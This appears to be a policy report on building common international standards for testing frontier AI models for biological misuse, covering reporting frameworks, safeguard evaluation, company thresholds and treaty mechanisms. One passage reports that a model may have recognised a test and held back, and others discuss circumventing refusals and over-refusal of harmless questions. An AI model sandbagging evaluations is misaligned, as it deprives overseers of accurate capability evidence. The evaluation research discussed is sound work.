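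These labels would prevent some false disagreements. If Institute A has tested Heron on textbook facts and Institute B has tested whether it can run part of a project alone, their results don't conflict, even if both call the test a "biology benchmark". But the labels don't set the questions, tools or comparison group. The Forum built the taxonomy for language models and expected to need more categories. Its *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) has since looked at general-purpose models that operate biological models.

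The Frontier Model Forum's other main contribution, *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, divides information into what developers should publish, share only within trusted networks, or keep private. The trusted networks include government agencies, other developers and selected researchers. Its advice agrees with STREAM's in many respects but differs on the points that matter most for comparing tests.

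| Information about a test | STREAM (McCaslin and colleagues) | Reporting tiers (Frontier Model Forum) |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparison scores | Public | Public |
| Sample question | Public, with hazardous parts removed | Public, with hazardous parts removed |
| Threat scenario | Attacker, route and capability public | Full version for trusted networks only |
| How testers drew out the model's abilities | Public, unless too sensitive | Broad outline may be public, details for trusted networks |
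| Specific weaknesses in a model | Not required | Private until fixed, or for a set time |

STREAM doesn't mark a developer down if an independent body vouches for details too sensitive to publish, so the two approaches are easier to reconcile than they appear in the table. A government institute could both belong to the trusted network and vouch for the test.

The Forum's experts disagreed about how much to publish on the methods used to draw out a model's abilities. Many wanted full publication, but there wasn't enough agreement to put these details in the public tier. The worry is that a method for getting the best from a model in a test may also help someone misuse it. But readers also need this information to understand why two institutes got different scores for Heron. The Forum's compromise would let a developer publish general facts, such as whether the model had tools and how many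 hours testers spent on it. For Heron, "with a literature search tool" would explain the whole gap, and it's hard to see what an attacker would learn from it.

How much a developer should publish also depends on what it finds. If Heron turned out to be dangerous, its developer might publish only an overall risk level. Some of the Forum's experts argue for more openness when a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. That would be a good rule for an international standard. A company can release a model without extra safeguards if it claims "no significant uplift", so outsiders have the most reason to check that claim. The details of a test that the model failed are also usually less hazardous.

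### GovAI's proposal for judging safeguards

STREAM and the Forum's tiers mostly concern what a model can do. As models become more capable, developers depend more on safeguards, but there is no agreed way to tell whether those safeguards work. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (2026) makes seven recommendations on this.

Two shared methods would make companies' results comparable. Under the first, developers would test their safeguards on shared benchmarks and break the results down by type of biological risk. They would also report how often a model wrongly refuses harmless questions, because otherwise a model that refused every biology question would get a perfect score. Under the second, they would report in a standard form how easily someone can get round the safeguards and how the model performs once they have.

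*BioTIER* shows what a shared benchmark could look like. Fifteen experts wrote its 542 prompts. A model should refuse 249 for ordinary users, and another 149 unless the user is a verified researcher. The other 144 are harmless, and a model should always answer them. *BioTIER* also points out that people can take a question one model has refused to another model, a problem no company can solve alone. But the prompts are all direct questions, so a good score is little evidence of how well a model would resist someone determined to get around its refusals.

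GovAI also recommends a separate result for each major deployment of a model. These would include the trusted-access versions, which GovAI also wants tested under the EU's rules, and products that other companies build on Heron, possibly with different safeguards. A single result for Heron might be accurate for the developer's public chat service but badly wrong for the other deployments.

Under two more recommendations, developers would specify how they will strengthen safeguards as a model gives more biological help, even if it stays within the same capability tier, and how they reassess safeguards after new findings. The last two would protect legitimate research by giving vetted scientists wider access and adding other forms of oversight wherever the model refuses less.

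GovAI also sketches "safeguard levels", which would rate a deployment's refusals, access controls, monitoring and other measures as a whole. The rating would depend on the attacker, so Heron's chat service might be rated adequate against a lone novice but inadequate against a skilled group. This would be convenient for a regulator, which could require a given level for a given capability.

Safeguards are hard to combine into one overall rating. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) sorts them by function, such as removing dangerous knowledge during training, but makes no claim about which combination is best, because researchers are still working out how to measure resistance to new kinds of attack. An overall rating could also hide a weak point; for example, Heron might earn a high level for strong refusals and careful vetting even if nobody reads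 the monitoring alerts. GovAI calls the framework preliminary, and its technical reports are not formally peer reviewed. The first three recommendations look ready for a reporting standard now, while the levels need several more years of evidence.

### The NTI and Concordia AI working group

These documents come almost entirely from American and British organisations. A standard that Chinese developers had no part in writing would have the same weakness as an annex to the G7 code. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) describes how NTI and Concordia AI have tried to avoid this by bringing together people from organisations in China, the EU, the UK and the US that develop or run biological evaluations, with technical input from SecureBio. The network of government institutes has no Chinese member, so the working group is one of the few places where testers from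 all four can compare methods.

The group will first work out when two results are comparable by identifying which conditions testers must hold constant and which differences they only need to report. NTI gives the example of a model's reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before answering. Changing it from "max" to "high" can change the score, but testers don't always report which setting they used.

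It will then map tests to published accounts of how an attack might happen and distinguish models that help beginners from those that extend what experts can do.

A third line of work examines the tests, including whether they measure what they are supposed to and give the same score when repeated. Finally, the group will consider what further evidence a developer needs before using each kind of result to decide on safeguards or release. NTI stresses that no test of a model's abilities, safeguards or uplift measures biological risk directly.

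The planned products include a research agenda, a taxonomy and a common reporting template. NTI said at the launch that the template is meant to be a "minimum reporting baseline". Its fields would cover the aim of the test, the system and procedure, the results, their uncertainty and limits, and the decision the results are meant to inform.

The most original item is an exercise in which all participants receive the same finding and decide how they would respond. If Institutes A and B took part and disagreed about Heron, the exercise would show whether they had interpreted the evidence differently, assumed different attackers or applied different thresholds. Negotiators would need to know which of these explained the disagreement, and a reporting template can't distinguish between them.

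Participants in the group may discuss only public information, and only in general terms. They can't exchange private questions or results, and the group will not test models or certify anyone's work. Given export controls and company secrecy, Chinese and American specialists probably couldn't attend without these rules. The rules also prevent the group from checking whether two laboratories get the same result from the same sensitive test.

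NTI doesn't publish the membership list, and participants aren't allowed to reveal who said what. This should make them franker about the weaknesses of their own tests. But an outside government can't tell whether the leading developers or the official institutes are taking part, so it will have trouble judging how much support a recommendation has.

In November 2026, NTI's website still described the group's findings and reporting conventions as future work. NTI had published its plan but no taxonomy or template. When the template appears, it will overlap heavily with STREAM. SecureBio has contributed to both, which improves the chances that they will match. If they don't, developers will have to choose between two formats that were both meant to be shared.

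### ISO/IEC standards on AI testing

International technical standards usually come from ISO and IEC, two organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, SC 42, dates from 2017, and ISO lists the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) as the committee's secretariat. None of SC 42's standards appears to cover tests for biological misuse.

The closest work is ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing AI. Part 2, a general overview, came out in November 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). Part 7 will cover red-teaming for AI of any kind. Part 8 is the most relevant to a model like Heron, because it deals with systems that take a written prompt and produce text. According to ISO/IEC, it covers quality, including safety, and contains guidance on red-teaming and on interpreting and documenting results. Its published summary doesn't mention biology, and a model that reads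 and writes DNA sequences would presumably fall outside Part 8.

Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) calls Part 8 the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI. Part 8's progress so far gives some idea of how long a biological standard would take. The vote on whether to begin work closed in June 2025 (ISO/IEC). Ten months later, delegates in Singapore were still discussing the proposal, and a working group has since prepared a draft. The last stages are also slow. Part 2 was published more than five months after its final draft was released, though the text was only 34 pages long and fairly uncontroversial.

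On that evidence, a biological standard proposed in early 2027 would probably not appear before 2029. Disputes over secrecy could easily delay it further, since rival powers would be discussing a weapons risk in the same committee. ISO and IEC also sell their standards to anyone, so the text could not contain sensitive test questions. Like a European standard, it would work best if it kept to definitions, test conditions and reporting fields.

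An American effort addresses biological misuse more directly. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited companies, officials, academics and civil society to help a committee called INCITS write a framework for the most capable general-purpose models, and named biological threats among the risks. The framework will cover risk management as a whole, so it may require biological tests without specifying them, much as the EU's code of practice does. Because ANSI is also the secretariat of the international committee, an American text could reach that committee fairly directly.

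Formal standards and the companies' own frameworks developed separately, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) argues that each could usefully draw on the other. In biology, the companies' documents are clearly ahead on substance. ISO and IEC can add a recognised procedure in which national bodies vote, and governments find it easier to refer to the resulting standards in law.

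### Whether industry has too much influence

Companies contributed to most of these documents, which leaves them open to the objection that they favor industry. The Frontier Model Forum designed its tiers to reflect its members' thinking. McCaslin and colleagues adapted or removed criteria that their advisers had flagged as sensitive, and tried to avoid giving company safety teams much extra work. Some of those advisers were familiar with testing inside the major companies. MLCommons, a consortium that includes many technology companies, is contributing to Part 8 of the ISO/IEC series, and two earlier parts cite its benchmarks as examples.

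Public institutions can also depend on money from AI developers. Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Part of the lab's job is to make sure that AI, including these two companies' models, doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon.

Nobody outside the developers knows enough to write a testing standard alone. Developers run most of the tests and control access to the models, and a standard written without them could easily demand something impossible or overlook something obvious. But this argument for including them would also justify giving them almost any amount of influence.

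Companies would presumably meet STREAM's criteria if they had shaped it to suit themselves, but three of the most detailed reports in the industry completely missed seven of them. The Forum's tiers seem closer to what companies already do. Many experts wanted developers to publish how they draw out a model's abilities, but the Forum left the details out of its public tier. None of the three companies that Reed and colleagues examined, all Forum members, had been publishing those details in full.

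The small number of specialists may be a bigger worry than company pressure. SecureBio's staff worked on both STREAM and *BioTIER*, and the organisation advises the NTI group and builds tests for the American and European authorities (SecureBio). GovAI's staff helped write STREAM, used it to grade companies and belong to the same European consortium. If these people share a blind spot, it will appear in every document, and agreement between the documents will look like independent confirmation. SecureBio has adopted sensible rules to protect its credibility, though it enforces them itself. They include publishing its own report next to the company's where the results are safe to disclose, and issuing corrections.

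A standard written entirely by a government would still need checks. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests on its diesel cars even though public authorities had set the limits.

A government could adopt the definitions and reporting fields in these documents largely unchanged, because a company gains little from a skewed definition of "benchmark". It should be more careful with the rules on what developers may keep secret and how bad a result must be before they have to act, because companies have the most to gain from leniency there.

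## Whether a common threshold for action can be set

The experts' documents do not specify which biological test results require a developer to act. At the Seoul summit, the companies promised to set their own thresholds, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each since revised theirs. The three now agree fairly closely on the threshold for helping people with basic training, but not on the one for novel weapons.

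### Help to people with basic training

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets its lower threshold at models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Its example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its "High" threshold at "meaningful counterfactual assistance", meaning help not otherwise available, that enables novices to create a known threat. It defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes attackers by their resources instead of their education. Its threshold covers all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and is set at uplift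 to "low to medium resourced actors" that adds expected harm "at severe scale".

Other companies chose a similar starting point. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* compares six members' thresholds as of May 2025. It found full agreement only on the importance of measuring how much models help low-skilled people.

The agreement is weaker than it looks, because every threshold depends on an undefined adjective such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's wording could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Gupta and colleagues did set "material" at a tenth of the scoring range on their own test, but nobody knows how much real danger that represents.

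The companies also use different baselines. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google with a world without generative AI. Anthropic used to compare with the online resources of 2023, but the current wording of its lower threshold gives no baseline. Suppose novices succeed at a task 10% of the time with 2021 tools, 25% with a model anyone can already download, and 28% with the imaginary model Heron. Heron adds 18 percentage points over OpenAI's baseline but only 3 over what is available today.

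The Frontier Model Forum notes that a fixed baseline year keeps the standard from shifting. If every developer compares its model with its competitors' latest, each release can look harmless while novices become steadily more capable. But a 2021 baseline will eventually describe conditions that no attacker faces. A regulator could ask for both figures, using the fixed-year figure to judge how dangerous AI has become and the current one to judge what withholding Heron would achieve.

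### Novel weapons

The companies differ much more over models that could help create a new kind of weapon.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for novel weapons | The model can replace scarce world-leading specialists for a well-resourced team | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the technical work for a novel or regulated one without people | None |
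| Planned response | Extend existing protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on the likeliest threats | Halt development until the company has specified good enough safeguards | None |
| Response at the lower threshold | Maintain or improve existing protections | Safeguards before outside release, and tighter security | Safeguards and a reasoned safety case before outside release |

Heron could cross OpenAI's upper threshold without crossing Anthropic's. OpenAI's wording would cover Heron if it helped a leading expert invent something the expert could not have invented alone, while Anthropic's wording concerns teams that lack such an expert. OpenAI would then have to stop developing the model, whereas Anthropic's plan for its upper threshold does not include a pause.

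In April 2026, Google added a lower level for CBRN attacks that could do "significant but not severe harm". Its framework also lets the company consider rivals' models when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if a similarly capable public model has few safeguards. This is logical for one company, but such a relative standard could let safeguards weaken across the industry.

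The thresholds are also tied to different amounts of harm. OpenAI's covers the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's upper threshold covers events at least as bad as COVID-19. California's law starts at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Setting a common threshold would require choosing among these amounts, and the choice affects which attackers and which tests matter.

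OpenAI's wording may change soon. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach when it published a second document to explain how its practices fit Californian and EU law. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company was rewriting the framework by August because a new model had come close to the critical threshold for cyberattacks.

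### Anthropic's trouble with its own wording

Anthropic found its thresholds hard to apply. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* quotes the company's safety report for Claude Opus 4.7, a model released in April 2026. On the lower threshold, Anthropic wrote that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes". The upper threshold then covered any model that could "significantly help" capable groups make far worse weapons, and Anthropic conceded that "many models already" met that description if it was taken literally. It nevertheless concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the upper threshold, because the literal reading did not match the danger it had in mind. It said it would probably revise the text.

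Anthropic revised its threshold within weeks, and describes the May revision as a way "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). The new upper threshold is much more exact, and its footnotes define most of the important terms. For example, a well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The specialists whom the model would replace number perhaps in the hundreds worldwide, and the model is compared with the best AI models of 2023. This suggests that developers can write clearer thresholds when they have to.

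But Anthropic kept essentially the same wording for the lower threshold in July, although it had also called that threshold hard to judge. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It proposes instead that a developer make "a strong argument" that its safeguards keep the risk low, and that third parties eventually judge such arguments. It accepts that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good assessment, and wants countries to harmonise their "standards of evidence".

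That flexibility is reasonable while tests go out of date so quickly. It also means Institutes A and B could not learn from Anthropic's policy which score would count as a fail for Heron.

### Risk as a product of stages

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* starts from expected harm rather than the adjectives companies use. It calculates risk by multiplying the number of attempts in a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm a success causes. An attack has several stages that must all succeed, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, given that the earlier stages succeeded.

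A hypothetical attack has four stages, each with an invented chance of success. An imaginary model, Heron, raises the chance only at stage 1, where the obstacle is mostly a lack of knowledge. A second imaginary model, Egret, has the same effect at stage 1 but also raises the chance at stage 3.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
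| Heron | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0018 |
| Egret | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0045 |

A test of knowledge alone would measure only stage 1, so it could overstate or understate a model's risk. It would make Heron look alarming because an attacker using Heron nearly always gets past that stage, although more than 99.8% of attempts would still fail. It would give Egret the same score, although Egret adds over four times as much to the overall chance of success. A model that raised only the chance of passing stage 3, to 0.5, would bring the overall chance to 0.0025. That is a bigger increase than Heron's, but the test would not detect it.

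An attack with a small chance of success can still pose a large risk. If there are ten attempts a year and each success kills 10,000 people, the expected number of deaths is 100 a year without AI, 180 with Heron and 450 with Egret. The added harm also depends on how a developer releases the model, so the researchers multiply it by a factor of 1 for ordinary public access, less for vetted users, and possibly more for a model that anyone can download and alter. If vetting cut the factor to 0.2, Heron's 80 additional expected deaths would fall to 16. Nobody has measured these factors well, and the researchers describe the ones they use for cyberattacks as their own assumptions.

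The simple product can also understate the danger, because an attacker who fails at a stage by one route may be able to try another. If stage 2 offers two independent routes, each with a chance of 0.1, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.19. The overall chance without any AI then rises from 0.001 to 0.0019, so overlooking the second route would cause a bigger error than Heron's help with stage 1 would.

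This model is better than a list of adjectives because people who disagree have to say which number they dispute. If Institute A thinks Heron can't help with stage 3 and Institute B thinks it can, they could design a test of that stage instead of arguing over the word "significant".

### Why the biological threshold has no number

The same researchers did propose a measurable minimum for cyberattacks. Testers can run a model repeatedly against a realistic simulated network, and any model that completes the whole attack even once within a set computing budget would need stronger safeguards. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten runs, and OpenAI applied its High safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten. A common minimum would have covered both models, but Mythos Preview crossed no formal threshold because Anthropic didn't have one for cyberattacks.

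Biology has no equivalent test, and for good reason nobody will run the whole process to create one. The researchers found no indicator that covered every stage, was accepted in the field, and still left room for strong models to score higher. The leading virology benchmark covers only part of the process, and outsiders cannot repeat Anthropic's expert trials.

Those trials also show how unreliable a numerical trigger would be. Anthropic had decided in advance to treat a twofold improvement in the quality of participants' written plans as a warning sign. The improvement was 1.82-fold with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97-fold with Opus 4.5, and Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no margins of error, so *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns that both the rise and the dip may be noise. Opus 4.6 may also have recognised the test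 and held back. A rule that treated 1.97 as safe and 2.00 as dangerous would have based a major commercial decision on a difference that nobody could reliably measure.

Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that there is almost nothing to check an estimate against. Banks and police forces record cybercrime, so errors in forecasts of it eventually become apparent. For biology, all three parts of the calculation depend on expert judgement. Specialists can estimate more carefully and give ranges, but they still can't validate the results against real attacks.

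The researchers therefore describe a future threshold without claiming that anyone could apply it now. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a computer would combine many plausible sets of estimates. The threshold would be met if the overall chance of success rose by more than an agreed factor, such as two, at the 90th percentile of the results. On a natural reading, a one-in-ten possibility that the model doubles the chance of success would be enough, so the rule is cautious by design. Most of the increase would also have to come from the stages that now stop attackers. With the invented figures above, Egret's 4.5-fold increase would pass a twofold threshold, but Heron's 1.8-fold increase would not.

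Nobody has yet collected the expert estimates that this rule needs. The European consortium building tests for the AI Office is working on the problem, with SaferAI leading the risk modelling. Experts also disagree about how far attackers can switch routes at each stage, and more careful calculation won't resolve that disagreement.

### What the laboratory trial can and can't settle

The best direct evidence on novices is the 2025 laboratory trial, in which 153 participants carried out harmless laboratory work, some with language models and some with only the internet. It found no significant improvement with the models. Of the participants with models, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. If the groups were about equal in size, four people with models and five without completed the set, so two or three more completions in the model group could easily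 have reversed the order.

The researchers also pooled results across the individual tasks and estimated that access to models made novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Models might therefore have reduced success by about a quarter, made no difference or more than doubled it. A dramatic effect, such as a fivefold improvement, now looks unlikely. But the interval includes values above and below a twofold threshold, so a regulator could not have determined from the trial whether the models had crossed it.

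A bigger trial would help, but researchers would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. This helps explain why SecureBio expects such studies to be so expensive.

The trial used models from mid-2025, and developers have replaced them several times since. No randomised laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published. The result is therefore weak evidence about Heron. In the four-stage example, the models of 2025 may have helped mainly with stage 1. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* argues that laboratory automation and biological design tools are already weakening the practical barriers at later stages, though none of the work it cites shows anyone completing the whole process. How long the 2025 result stays relevant depends largely on how fast those barriers weaken.

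### Whether to require tests that are still weak

In December 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* reviewed four studies of whether chatbots help people plan an attack. One had no comparison group that used only the internet. RAND's study of 45 people and OpenAI's of 100 found no statistically significant benefit, and Anthropic reported "minor uplift" with few details. All four concerned information and planning, which are only an early part of the process. The paper concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. It warned against mandating weak assessments and called for better theories and experiments before tests become mandatory.

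They added that dismissing the risk altogether "would be irresponsible". The lead author worked for the research arm of Cohere, whose safety framework does not cover biology, although several co-authors came from universities and the Ada Lovelace Institute. Their reassurance about the models is out of date, but their criticism of the tests has held up better. They wanted assessments that covered the whole chain from idea to harm. Nineteen months later, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* tried to build a threshold on that basis and found the evidence missing.

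The precautionary reply is that good evidence may arrive too late. OpenAI writes that severe risks may require significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized". A regulator that waits to validate a biological threshold against real attacks cannot act until those attacks have happened. Unnecessary safeguards are also easier to reverse than the release of a dangerous model. They make a model refuse some legitimate scientists, which is a real loss, but the developer can correct it, while nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

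Both companies have acted on this reasoning. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its lower threshold, so it provisionally applied the stronger protections and released the model. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5 later that year, while stating that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model had reached High.

The critics still have a valid point about what the law should require. Precaution justifies acting on weak evidence, but it doesn't make a test more accurate. A law requiring Heron to score below 40% on a virology quiz would give official backing to a test that doesn't cover most of the steps in the chain.

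The two positions are compatible if the law requires safeguards by default and allows test results to justify relaxing them. A developer would have to test Heron at each stage where AI could plausibly help, report the results in a format such as STREAM, and keep strong safeguards unless it could show that they were unnecessary. The developer would bear the burden of proof, so inconclusive evidence would leave the safeguards in place. Institutes A and B could then disagree about how dangerous Heron was and still agree on what its developer had to do.

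A common rule set at the lower threshold would do little to distinguish the leading models, because Anthropic and OpenAI have treated their strongest models as at or above that threshold since 2025. In practice, the rule would set minimum safeguards for all of them. It would still be worth having because it would also apply to competitors that have never set a biological threshold.

Halting a model requires better evidence than adding safeguards, because a mistaken halt would do far more harm than extra refusals. The decision to halt falls under the upper threshold, where the three companies agree least and most existing tests are least informative because they were designed around novices. Governments could reasonably adopt a common rule on safeguards now and wait to set a numerical threshold for a halt until experts have produced estimates for each stage.

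## Ways to make a technical standard binding across borders

A common standard, even one as modest as a shared form for reporting biological-misuse tests, would change little if developers could ignore it. Governments have faced the same problem with ships, food, chemicals and the ozone layer. They have usually put the legal duty in one document and the technical detail in another, so that experts can revise the detail without renegotiating the duty.

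### A framework treaty with later protocols

Governments can begin with a treaty that sets only general aims and a schedule of meetings, and negotiate the demanding parts later as protocols, which are separate treaties that each state may join or refuse. They used this approach to protect the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required little beyond research and cooperation. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol set dates for cutting ozone-depleting chemicals and restricted trade in them with countries that hadn't joined. Every UN member eventually joined.

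Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues proposed this structure for AI in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a 2024 paper for CIGI, a Canadian think tank. For biology, the convention might require states to ensure that someone evaluates capable models, and a protocol might then define "novice" and specify the reporting form.

States may never agree on a protocol, or the most important state may stay out of it. Talks on a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol to the 1992 climate convention but never ratified it. Ozone-depleting chemicals were also easier to regulate, because a few companies made most of them and substitutes were becoming available. A few companies make the leading general-purpose AI models too, but the makers of specialised biological models are scattered, and a weaker model is a poor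 substitute for a capable one.

### A technical annex that changes without ratification

Some treaties have a technical annex that governments can change without sending each amendment to their parliaments. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists controlled chemicals in schedules, and SOLAS, the maritime safety convention, sets detailed rules for ship construction and equipment. The Montreal Protocol has a quick procedure for tightening its reduction schedules.

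| Text | How a change passes | Who can escape it | Time until it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention (schedules) | The executive council recommends it and no state objects within 90 days. After an objection, the members' conference decides | Nobody | Up to about 14 months if nobody objects |
| SOLAS (technical annex) | Two-thirds of the governments voting adopt it, and silence then counts as acceptance | A government that objects | At least 18 months |
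| Montreal Protocol (reduction schedules) | Consensus or, failing that, a special majority | Nobody | Normally 6 months after notification |

A change to the chemical schedules can take 14 months, with up to 60 days for the director-general to evaluate the proposal, 90 for the council, 90 for objections and normally 180 before the change takes effect. The first real use took about 20 months. Governments proposed adding new families of chemicals in October 2018, after that year's nerve agent attack in Salisbury, and the additions took effect in June 2020.

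The 1960 version of SOLAS required two-thirds of governments to accept each amendment explicitly, and several sets of amendments never took effect because too few governments replied. SOLAS therefore switched to tacit acceptance, which treats silence as consent. An amendment now takes effect unless more than a third of the governments object, or governments whose fleets together make up at least half the world's merchant tonnage do.

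A biological annex could give similar weight to governments that host most of the leading developers. This would give the United States a near-veto, but the United States probably would not join without one.

In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, published a draft AI agreement that would let a technical body revise the computing thresholds. An annex on biological misuse could contain definitions, reporting fields and test conditions instead of thresholds.

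A simplified procedure helps only once the parent treaty is in force, and states still have to ratify the treaty in the ordinary way. Even 14 months is slow for AI evaluation standards, since a leading developer may release several models in that time.

### A treaty that gives outside standards legal weight

A treaty can also refer to standards that another body writes. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, run by two UN agencies, publishes voluntary food standards. Since 1995, a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement has presumed that a country's food-safety rule is lawful if it conforms to them. A country may be stricter, but it needs a scientific justification if another member complains, so governments pay close attention to the Codex standards.

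Cihon argued in *Standards for AI Governance* (2019) that trade rules could help spread international AI standards in much the same way. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires governments to base their technical regulations on suitable international standards where these exist. If ISO and IEC wrote a standard for biological evaluations, a country that required Heron's developer to follow it would have a good defence against a complaint that its rule was a disguised trade barrier.

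Drafting a standard becomes more political when the standard carries legal weight. In 1995 the Codex Commission approved limits for growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29. The EU, which had already banned such beef, later lost a WTO case brought by the United States and Canada, kept its ban and faced retaliatory tariffs. Delegates would fight harder over the definition of "uplift" if a trade dispute might depend on it.

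Relying on trade law also has a drawback, because it limits how strict a country's rules may be but doesn't require the country to have any. A government could leave Heron untested without breaking WTO rules, but it might have to defend an unusually demanding test. It is unclear whether rules on goods cover a model used over the internet. Referring to outside standards would work better in a treaty that already required testing, since the reference would then settle which test counts.

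### Accepting each other's test results

Mutual recognition lets a company test once and use the results in several countries. The best precedent for biological-misuse evaluations is the OECD's system for chemicals, which dates from 1981. If a laboratory follows the agreed test guidelines and good laboratory practice, the other participating countries must accept its data. National inspectors check the laboratories. Some countries outside the OECD also take part, including India and South Africa.

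Participating countries accept the same test data but draw their own conclusions from it, so one government may ban a chemical that another allows. This arrangement would suit Institutes A and B well. They could agree that Heron scored 46% with a search tool under stated conditions, while each decided for itself whether 46% was too high. Any disagreement would then be about policy, and nobody would have to pay for the test twice.

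The EU's AI Act allows bodies outside the EU to assess high-risk AI systems if their country has an agreement with the EU, but this procedure does not cover evaluations of general-purpose models. The closest equivalent for those models is the joint exercises of the Network of government institutes, but none of these exercises has dealt with biology.

Recognition requires trust in the foreign laboratory and a steady flow of information, and a government can interrupt that flow. According to the news report *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), the Trump administration had blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models, and lifted the block on 11 October 2026. The two countries had the closest testing partnership in the world. An agreement that let each government decide whether to allow access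 could fail just when a new model made that access important.

### Market access and purchasing conditions

A large market can spread its rules abroad without a treaty, as the EU may be doing with its AI Act. A government can also set standards through its own purchasing. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* proposes that the United States require an independent biological evaluation of any model the federal government buys or deploys. Developers that submitted their models early and dealt with the risks would get some protection from lawsuits. SecureBio would probably gain work from the rule.

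If the United States adopted this condition and Heron's developer wanted federal customers, the developer would hire an approved evaluator, hand over the report and fix the problems before signing a contract. Other governments could write the same condition into their own contracts. If they all named the same reporting standard, developers would find it hard to avoid, even without a treaty.

But a buyer has power only over companies that want to sell to it. A developer that gives its model away or sells only to private customers could ignore the condition, and the next administration could withdraw it. The conditions might also differ from country to country, in which case Heron's developer would have to produce several reports on the same test.

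SecureBio also describes a case in which a government acted without an agreed procedure. When Anthropic released its Fable model in 2026, American officials feared that people could get around its safeguards. The Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model, and Anthropic withdrew it worldwide. One government's decision, based on informal talks, had cut off users everywhere, and other countries had no common test to examine. The department later lifted the restrictions.

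### DNA synthesis screening as a precedent

The nearest biological precedent is screening orders for synthetic DNA. Scientists send a sequence as a text file to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it. Screening means comparing the sequence with those known to be dangerous and checking who the customer is. Screening faces many of the same difficulties as model evaluation, including a small industry, sensitive test material and technology that changes faster than its rules.

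The United States began with voluntary guidance on screening synthetic DNA orders. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a draft in November 2009, received 22 responses and issued the final *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010) the following October. HHS (2023) replaced it with guidance that set baseline standards and recognised that screening should expand as scientists learned which sequences contribute to disease.

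In 2024 ISO published ISO 20688-2, a standard on synthesised genes that includes biosecurity screening. The same year IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation that NTI helped to set up, opened in Geneva. It offers free screening software and helps develop standards. Neither ISO nor IBBIS can compel a company to screen its orders.

A 2024 US framework made DNA screening binding through research funding, by requiring scientists with federal life-science funding to buy from suppliers that screened. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) explains that suppliers examined each stretch of 200 nucleotides, the units of DNA, and could choose their own software. Stricter rules were due on 13 October 2026. Eleven days earlier, Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that suppliers would have to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they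 do, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. The government had promised guidance on how to do this but had not issued it.

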